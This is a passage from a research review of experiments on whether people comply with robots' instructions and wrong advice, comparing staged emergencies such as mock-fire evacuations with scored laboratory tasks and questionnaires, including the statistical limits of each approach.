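Manzey's second experiment also showed trust and checking diverging over time. When students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of a two-hour session, their trust fell sharply, then recovered slowly over the next 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not seen an early failure. A trust questionnaire near the end would have missed much of the early failure's effect.

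### Asking people why they complied

When a robot gives an instruction, people may have no information to check. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, examined first encounters with an unfamiliar robot. They criticised the mock-fire experiment by Robinette and colleagues for asking participants whether following the robot showed that they trusted it, because the question could prompt people to say yes. The researchers instead asked, "Why did you comply?"

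The robot made three requests. In the first, a fire alarm sounded and the robot asked the person to follow it to the assembly point. In the second, it asked the person to place a driving licence or other identification on the robot's back. In the third, it said that a nearby cleaning robot had malfunctioned and asked the person to unplug its internet cable.

In one study, 46 people at a university watched videos of a Turtlebot, a box on wheels, and a TIAGo, which has a partly human-like body. They then said in interviews whether they would comply with the robots' requests. In another study, 50 people online considered the same requests, first without knowing who had deployed the robot and then assuming that a specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had deployed it. The table shows the share who said they would comply.

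| Request | Turtlebot video | TIAGo video | Online | Online, specialist deployed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

Compliance depended far more on the request than on the robot. During a fire alarm, 93 per cent of people would follow a TIAGo robot, but only 25 per cent would hand over identification when the same robot asked for it. If compliance measured trust in the robot alone, it should not have varied this much between requests.

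People's reasons help explain the variation. Some said they would follow the robot during the alarm because they had no idea where else to go. One person wrote, "my only option is to follow". Another would rather bet that the robot belonged to the organisation than risk being caught in a fire, which resembles the bet in the earlier calculation. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that compliance indicates trust only when people feel both that they are at risk and that they have a choice. They concluded that people saw no choice in the fire scenario, that the cable scenario seemed to involve little risk, and that only the request for identification had enough of both.

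Other people made their own assumptions about the robot's role. One person who was asked for identification assumed that the robot was checking whether visitors were allowed in the office. Others compared it with robots from films or with their own vacuum cleaners. Such assumptions can lead people to comply without evidence that the particular robot is competent.

Knowing that a specialist had deployed the robot raised compliance by 12 percentage points for both the identification and the cable. This suggests that some people were judging the organisation behind the robot. However, mentioning a specialist also reminded some participants that a robot could be programmed to say anything, so such reassurance may not always work.

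The percentages are less certain than the reasons. Judging by the percentages, the video study had only about 14 to 16 people for each combination of robot and request, so the gap between the two robots on the cable request is about four people. The share willing to unplug the cable was also far lower in the online study than in the video study. The studies differed in participants and presentation, so either could explain the difference.

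People in these studies predicted what they would do, without actually smelling smoke, handing over a licence or touching a cable. Someone who calmly refuses to follow a robot on a screen might follow it in a real alarm, or the reverse. Participants may also have thought of their explanations after choosing, to justify the choice, as the researchers suspected of some invented roles. None of the requests was demonstrably wrong, so the figures are compliance rates rather than commission error rates.

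### Obeying when there is nothing to believe

People can also obey a robot that offers no judgement for them to trust. Konrad Maj and colleagues had participants change the extensions of computer files, a deliberately tedious job, while either a person or the humanoid robot Pepper supervised them. When a participant showed reluctance, for instance by pausing for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reported in 2025 that 63 per cent of people obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed the person.

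Participants changed an average of 224 files for the robot and 355 for the person. They averaged 82 seconds per file with the robot and 23 seconds with the person. Multiplying these averages would imply about five hours of work for the robot and a little over two for the person, so a few very slow participants may have inflated the robot's average time per file. The results still suggest that people can obey a robot while putting in less effort.

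*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes a related experiment in which participants practised searching low-resolution radar images for hostile vehicles. They could move on to a test whenever they felt ready, but the first four times they tried, a coach urged them to keep practising. The researchers adapted the coach's increasingly forceful prompts from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to give what they believed were electric shocks.

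The first study had 60 civilians, and the second had 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. The table gives the average extra time they practised after first asking to stop.

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid robot | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a human-sized robot | – | 7.8 minutes |

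People did two to three times as much extra practice for a human coach as for a robot, and the amount did not differ reliably between the robots. Unlike the people renaming files, these participants worked about as accurately for the robots as for the human.

The participants' compliance is a poor measure of how much they believed in the coach's expertise. Several complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn. The computer also showed everyone invented scores just above the pass mark, which gave them reason to think they were ready. But more practice could still have improved their results, so obeying the coach was not a commission error.

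No group practised without a coach, so some of the extra minutes may reflect the participants' own wish to improve. The researchers also excluded seven civilians who did not finish within the hour. If they ran over because they kept agreeing to practise, excluding them would make the civilians seem less compliant than they were.

### The experimenter behind the robot

In all of these experiments, participants may also have followed the advice because of experimental demand, the pressure they feel to do what they think the experimenter wants. In the coaching study, the experimenter introduced the robot coach before leaving the room, and the researchers acknowledged that the experimenter's role would probably encourage people to continue even without a coach.

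Participants may also follow a robot's wrong advice because they believe the experimenter will keep them safe. A volunteer in a university building can reasonably assume that researchers would not send people into a dangerous room or let them cause serious damage, so following a strange instruction carries less risk than it would elsewhere. These participants are trusting the university rather than the robot.

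Researchers can limit these effects in several ways. The coaching study excluded people who recognised Milgram's prompts or suspected the deception. Manzey and colleagues hid their question about trust in the aid among 18 questions about different parts of the system, so that students would not guess which answer mattered. Neither method removes the belief that the experimenter would not let participants come to harm, which people can hold even if they fully accept the cover story.

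Researchers could test for that belief by asking participants afterwards how dangerous they thought the situation was and who they thought was responsible for their safety. They could also vary who introduces the robot. If people complied much more often when the experimenter introduced it than when a building manager did, that would suggest the experimenter's authority explained part of the result.

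Demand does not always increase commission errors. In the life-support simulation, the experimenters explicitly told students to check each diagnosis, so a student eager to please would have opened more readings. This may be why the students checked so much. It also offers another explanation for looking without seeing, since some students may have opened the readings mainly to follow the instructions. An unobserved operator might not have opened them at all.

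### Does the motive matter for safety?

A person who follows a robot towards a blocked exit is in danger whatever the reason, so safety researchers can reply that only the behaviour matters. This is a good defence of one kind of claim, that people will often act on a wrong instruction in conditions like those of the experiment. It also supports the conclusion that designers should not count on users to catch a robot's mistakes.

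Following a robot's wrong advice does not by itself show that people trust robots too much, because trust is a state of mind and people can follow for other reasons. It is also weak evidence of what people would do in other settings, where those reasons may be absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 people follow a robot in a mock fire, 30 of them only because they assume that the experimenters have made the building safe. If those 30 would refuse in a real fire and the others behaved the same way, 60 would follow. If all 90 had followed because they knew no other way out, all 90 might also follow in a real fire.

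People's reasons for following wrong advice also affect which remedy will work. Better exit signs could help people who follow a robot because they see no alternative, while warnings about the robot's reliability might only leave them without a route to follow. In Manzey's first experiment, software that forced students to open every necessary reading could have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors, because the other 11 students had already opened them all. Making students type in what each reading showed might have helped more.

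Researchers can sometimes find a remedy without knowing why people follow wrong advice. In Manzey's second experiment, 9 of 44 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis when it was the first they had encountered, compared with 2 of 44 who had already seen one. But the kind of failure mattered. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen the aid miss faults were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

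## What do natural settings and scored tasks each measure well?

Natural settings are best for testing whether people will act on a robot's instruction when they think something real depends on it. Researchers can best measure how often people follow advice that is certainly wrong, and how many of their errors the advice caused, with scored tasks. Researchers have rarely tested the same situation both ways, so an apparent effect of realism may come from other differences between experiments.

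"Natural" settings include staged ones, such as a mock fire, if people respond as they would in everyday life. The two approaches typically differ as follows:

| | Natural setting | Scored task |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | People may believe the danger or request is real | People know it is a task, and errors usually cost them little |
| Known right answer | Often none | Set in advance |
| Observations | Usually one choice per person | Often several wrong recommendations per person, sometimes 40 |
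| Unaided baseline | Rare, because it needs a group that faces the same situation without a robot | Easy to get by giving the same items to people without advice |
| Repeatability | Passers-by, noise and timing vary | Other researchers can reuse the same items |
| Ethics | Often requires deception, and researchers must keep people safe | Risks are usually small, though many tasks use an invented AI |

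### A delivery robot in a library

*Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, a study by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues in a working university library, shows how hard it is to control a natural setting. The researchers asked students to follow a robot, driven by a hidden experimenter, and deliver packages at three stops. On one route, the last stop was a door whose sign warned that it was an emergency exit and that an alarm would sound.

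None of the 12 individuals and two pairs of friends on this route opened the door, and Washburn and colleagues concluded that they did not overtrust the robot. But the robot never clearly asked them to open it. It beeped, and in some trials it also waited for a minute or nudged the door. One student left the package on the floor, reasoning that a delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door. Some students were unsure what the robot wanted, so they weren't refusing an instruction when they left the door closed.

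Events in the library also disrupted the experiment. In two trials, someone opened the emergency exit from the other side, and in another two, a tour group walked into the robot's path. Ten more students followed the robot but delivered no packages, eight of them in the week before final exams. The researchers classed these trials as invalid. But the ten students had said the instructions were clear, so excluding them may overstate how compliant the whole group was.

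The study did measure whether people noticed their surroundings, which a puzzle on a screen would miss. On a second route, the robot stopped beside another emergency exit, and the researchers later asked whether people had noticed the exit. Six of 14 individuals and pairs had noticed it when the robot only made sounds, compared with none of six when the robot spoke. Washburn and colleagues concluded that a more engaging robot draws attention away from the surroundings. That would matter in an evacuation, but if speech had no effect, chance would still produce a split this extreme in that direction about 8 per cent of the time.

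### Evacuations on a screen and in a building

Evacuation research offers the closest comparison between the two approaches because overlapping groups of researchers used both. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through virtual mazes and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. They often stopped using a robot that had failed them, but in the mock fire, all 13 people who had seen the robot guide badly still followed it.

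In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner used a more detailed simulation of an office. They recruited 480 people online and paid them $3 each. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a figure of eight around an office. The screen then announced an emergency and showed a 40-second countdown. The robot directed the participant to the right, and in half the conditions a crowd of animated people ran to the left. The two exits were equally far away, and neither was visible from the starting point.

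One robot led the way in some conditions, and three robots used the handoff method in others. The table shows the share of people who followed the robots' directions. Each condition had about 60 people.

| | Robot had guided well | Robot had guided badly |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| One robot, crowd going the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Handoff, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Handoff, crowd going the other way | 2% | 3% |

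Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues later used one of these conditions as a baseline in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. In that condition, a single robot that had guided people badly competed with a crowd and gave no explanation. 77.97 per cent of people followed the crowd and 12 per cent followed the robot.

The mock fire had no crowd, so its closest match in the simulation is the test with no crowd and a single robot that had guided badly. In that test 60 per cent of people followed the robot, compared with 100 per cent in the mock fire. The gap between the virtual and physical results is therefore about 40 percentage points, rather than the 88 that a comparison with the 12 per cent would give. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 47 to 72 per cent for the simulation and from 75 to 100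 per cent for the 13 people in the mock fire.

Realism is one possible explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways:

- **The alternatives.** The virtual exits were equally far away and equally unfamiliar. In the mock fire, people knew the way they had come in, but that hallway contained smoke.
- **The robot's label.** The physical robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and lit up in the emergency. The virtual robot communicated only by moving and gesturing.
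- **The time limit.** Only the virtual participants saw a countdown.
- **The delay.** The virtual emergency began as soon as people had answered a question about how well the robot had guided them. In the mock fire, they also read a magazine article before the alarm.
- **The participants.** One group worked online for $3. The other came to a university building for $10 and had met the experimenters.
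- **The scoring.** The simulation counted people as following only if they reached the right corridor, so someone who started to follow and ran out of time did not count.

Another possible reason why bad guidance had no visible effect in the mock fire is that participants had no other guide to follow. In the simulation, bad guidance made people 33 percentage points less likely to follow the guide when they could follow a crowd instead, but only 15 points less likely when they could not. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 15 points about 8 per cent of the time. People may give up on a poor guide mainly when they have another one.

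When the robot had guided well, the virtual and physical results were much closer. In the simulation, 75 per cent followed a single robot when there was no crowd. In the later physical evacuations, 12 of 14 people (86 per cent) followed a single robot, and with so few people, chance could easily explain the difference.

The results of the two approaches differed more for the handoff method. Nayyar and Wagner concluded from the simulation that a robot leading the way was much more effective than a handoff. But in the physical evacuations, which used both methods, about 95 per cent of people followed the robots' guidance. Unless very few of those people had handoff robots, the method cannot have failed as badly as it did in the simulation. A designer who relied on the simulation might have rejected a workable system.

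Simulations still have a practical advantage. Nayyar and Wagner note that physical evacuations are expensive, usually require deception and may require researchers to show that the procedure is safe. They therefore use simulations to choose which ideas to test physically. The COVID-19 pandemic also delayed the physical experiments, while the online work could continue.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues used the same simulation to test four messages, with about 60 people for each. All four came from a robot that had guided badly and was competing with a crowd:

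| What the robot's message added | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Testing five versions in a smoke-filled building would have required about 300 people and 300 false alarms. The message that mentioned an emergency robot also gives some reason to think the label on the physical robot mattered. But the no-message group came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between it and the other four.

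The last message was misleading because the two exits were equally far away. People could not check this from where they stood, and following the robot did them no harm. A virtual evacuation can therefore provide many repeatable observations without offering a wrong answer, so none of these percentages is a commission error rate.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues acknowledged that people may behave very differently in real evacuations. They predicted that a reason with no useful content, such as "because I am a robot", might influence people more under real stress. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), Wagner, Robinette and Howard reported that their experiments partly supported and partly conflicted with their theory, which treats trust as a response to risk.

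The researchers set up the physical experiment to test whether people would trust a rescue robot at all. Afterwards, Wagner told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that it might be more important to learn how to stop people from trusting such robots too much. Natural settings are useful for finding new questions like this because people can respond in ways the researchers did not expect.

### How much can one choice per person show?

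All 26 people in the main mock-fire experiment followed the robot, but this does not mean that everyone would. If the true rate is p, and people choose independently, the chance that all 26 follow is p²⁶. A 95 per cent confidence interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so its lower limit is the value of p for which:

p²⁶ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.87

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of 87 per cent, at which about one person in eight would refuse. For the 13 people who had seen bad guidance, the lower limit is 75 per cent. Researchers would need 72 people, all of whom followed, to raise it to 95 per cent. In the library, none of the 14 individuals and pairs opened the emergency exit, but by the same calculation the true rate could be as high as 23 per cent.

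The interval covers only chance variation in who took part, not how people's behavior might differ in another building or with a different robot.

One choice per person also cannot separate a person's general tendency from the effect of the situation. Suppose that 60 of 100 people follow a robot. Perhaps 60 of them would always follow and 40 never would. Or perhaps all 100 are alike, and each has a 60 per cent chance of following on any occasion. A single choice gives the same total in both cases, but a second choice would reveal the difference:

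| | Follow both times | Follow once | Never follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people always follow, 40 never do | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Everyone has a 60% chance each time | 36 | 48 | 16 |

It would make sense to look for traits that distinguish the followers in the first case, but not in the second, where no such traits would exist. When everyone follows, as in the mock fire, researchers have no refusers to compare with the followers.

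Repeated trials can estimate how often each person follows wrong advice, but many experiments include too few. Someone who follows three of six wrong recommendations could have a true rate between about 12 and 88 per cent. For someone who follows 20 of 40, the range narrows to roughly 35 to 65 per cent.

More trials help less in estimating the average for the whole group, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. A standard formula gives the number of independent people that the data are worth:

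effective number = people × trials / (1 + (trials − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. It is 0 if the choices are unrelated and 1 if the person always does the same thing. With 26 people, six wrong-advice trials each and a ρ of 0.5, the 156 choices give about as much information as one choice from each of 45 people. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as one choice from each of the 26 people.

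Participants can also learn over repeated trials that the advice sometimes fails, so a rate based on 40 failures may be a poor predictor of how people respond to the first. A small experiment cannot measure both first responses and differences between people well, because the former requires many participants and the latter requires many failures per participant.

### Do realistic tasks produce less automation bias?

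Realism also depends on who takes part and whether the decision matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* suggested that differences in participants' expertise and personal stake explain why nine studies of explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their recommendations) found automation bias and four did not.

The survey's more detailed description covers ten studies that found bias, which gives 14 in total:

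| | Found bias | Did not find bias |
|---|---|---|
| Experts doing tasks like their own work | 3 | 4 |
| Online workers, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks | 7 | 0 |

This pattern supports the suggestion only weakly. If the kind of participant and task made no difference, all four studies without bias would fall in the top row 3.5 per cent of the time. If one of the four belonged in the bottom row instead, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur by chance about 17 per cent of the time. The survey also grouped the studies after their results were known, which makes it easier to find a neat division.

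Task difficulty is another possible explanation. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict something uncertain, and the survey acknowledges that people may depend more on AI for such predictions because the predictions are harder. The survey could not easily separate the effect of difficulty from that of expertise, because only one of the studies it reviewed reported how complex its data were, and only one reported how clear-cut its cases were.

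Other evidence suggests that expertise alone does not prevent automation bias. Very experienced radiologists graded mammograms correctly less than half the time when a supposed AI system gave wrong suggestions, and professional pilots shut down engines after a false fire message. But no patients or passengers were at risk in those experiments, so they do not test whether real stakes would make experts more careful.

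Participants in the explainable-AI studies showed less automation bias on more realistic tasks, but those in the evacuation studies complied more in the more realistic setting. Researchers therefore cannot assume that laboratory measurements are always too high or always too low. One reason may be that realism can make advice easier or harder to check. A doctor working on a familiar kind of case can compare the advice with what they already know, whereas a visitor in a smoky building has almost nothing to compare it with.

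### Questionnaires are more common than either approach

Many researchers who study trust in robots do not test whether people follow advice. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, reviewed 33 experiments published in 2018 and the first part of 2019. According to their summary table, 26 used a questionnaire, including 14 that used nothing else, and 19 used an objective measure, such as how often a person took over a robot's task. Seven measured trust by how people used a robot's advice.

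More recent reviews found a similar pattern. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles, seven of which were themselves reviews. Of the other 27 articles, 19 used only questionnaires or interviews, and eight combined several measures. The classification had no category for studies that measured only behaviour.

*Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviews 47 studies of older adults. Participants interacted directly with a robot in only 23 of them. The other studies used pictures, videos or simulations, or showed no robot. People answering one questionnaire had to say whether they would trust the robot if it gave them advice, which meant predicting their reaction to a situation they might never have experienced.

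Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, identify 30 ways to measure trust. Researchers most often wrote their own questions, and many used only one. Kohn and colleagues warn that such questions may not measure what the researcher intends, and that answers do not always match behaviour.

In the evacuation simulation, for example, 47 per cent of people across the four message conditions reported choosing to use the robot's guidance, but only 31 per cent ended up in the corridor it had indicated. Some may have started to follow and then run out of time or changed their minds. In a second experiment with two messages, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent. A researcher with only the questionnaire would not have known which experiment had the larger gap.

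Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues point out that a busy person may follow a system they distrust, while a person who sees a high risk may rely on their own judgement instead. They recommend using questionnaires and behavioural measures together. That suits a study of trust, but a researcher who wants to know how often people act on wrong advice needs to count those actions directly, though a questionnaire may help explain the count.

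### Designs that combine the two approaches

Manor and colleagues combined a lifelike interaction with a scored task. Students searched outdoors with a robotic dog, which then advised them on puzzles. The students gained some real experience with the robot, and the researchers could count known wrong answers. But the study had no unaided group, and the switch from searching to puzzles makes the results harder to interpret.

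**A lifelike task can be paired with a questionnaire.** Gul and colleagues describe an experiment by Loghmani and colleagues in which people tried to escape from a room within a time limit, with help from the humanoid robot Pepper. The researchers recorded whether each person followed Pepper's instructions and gave them a questionnaire about attitudes to robots before and after the task, so they could compare what people did with how their attitudes changed. But a single yes-or-no result per person cannot show how consistently that person would follow a robot.

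Law and Scheutz describe an experiment by Christensen and colleagues in which people moved through a maze without being able to see, while a robot told them where to turn. It eventually became obvious that the robot was leading them in a circle. The researchers measured how long people kept following its directions, which gives more detail than recording only whether they followed or refused. This measure doesn't show whether people who continued still believed the robot or had no other way to navigate.

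**Professional decisions with good and bad advice.** Gombolay and colleagues had a robot or a computer suggest to nurses how to assign work on a ward, and made some of the suggestions deliberately poor. According to Law and Scheutz, people accepted poor suggestions more often from the computer than from the robot. This design tests people with relevant expertise on advice whose quality is known. Finding out what would happen with real patients would also require a test on a working ward, where researchers could not ethically plant harmful advice.

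*Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, a Georgia Tech thesis, examined advice from a robot in two scored tasks, problem-solving and simulated driving. Its model could predict when people would take the advice, but was less accurate when the robot made mistakes. Using two tasks tests whether a finding depends on one kind of problem, but both can still lack the pressure of a real emergency.

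None of these designs isolates the effect of realism. To do that, researchers could stage the same office evacuation on a screen and in a real building, with the same exits, robot, instructions and time limit. They would randomly assign people from one pool to the two versions, and have some in each version evacuate without a robot. One exit could be visibly blocked, so following the robot towards it would be a clear error. Each person would still make only one choice, so the experiment would need hundreds of people to detect a modest difference.

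The best measure depends on the question:

| Research question | Suitable measure | What the study also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Will people follow a robot in an emergency? | Share who follow it in a staged emergency | A group without a robot, and a record of the available exits |
| How often do people act on wrong advice? | Compliance on wrong-advice trials | Answers the researchers know, with the first failure reported separately |
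| How many errors does the advice cause? | Error rate with wrong advice minus the unaided error rate | A separate group doing the same items without advice |
| Can people tell right advice from wrong? | Compliance gap or d′ | Trials with right and wrong advice, and people's own answers or an estimate of them |
| Who is most likely to follow wrong advice? | Each person's rate over many wrong-advice trials | More than one task, and a check on whether people learn from the failures |
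| Do people check advice before acting? | Click logs or eye tracking | Questions about what they saw, asked immediately afterwards |
| Do people trust the robot? | A tested questionnaire alongside behaviour | Measurements before and after the robot fails |
| Does realism change what people do? | The same choice on a screen and in a building | Random assignment, with everything else kept as similar as possible |
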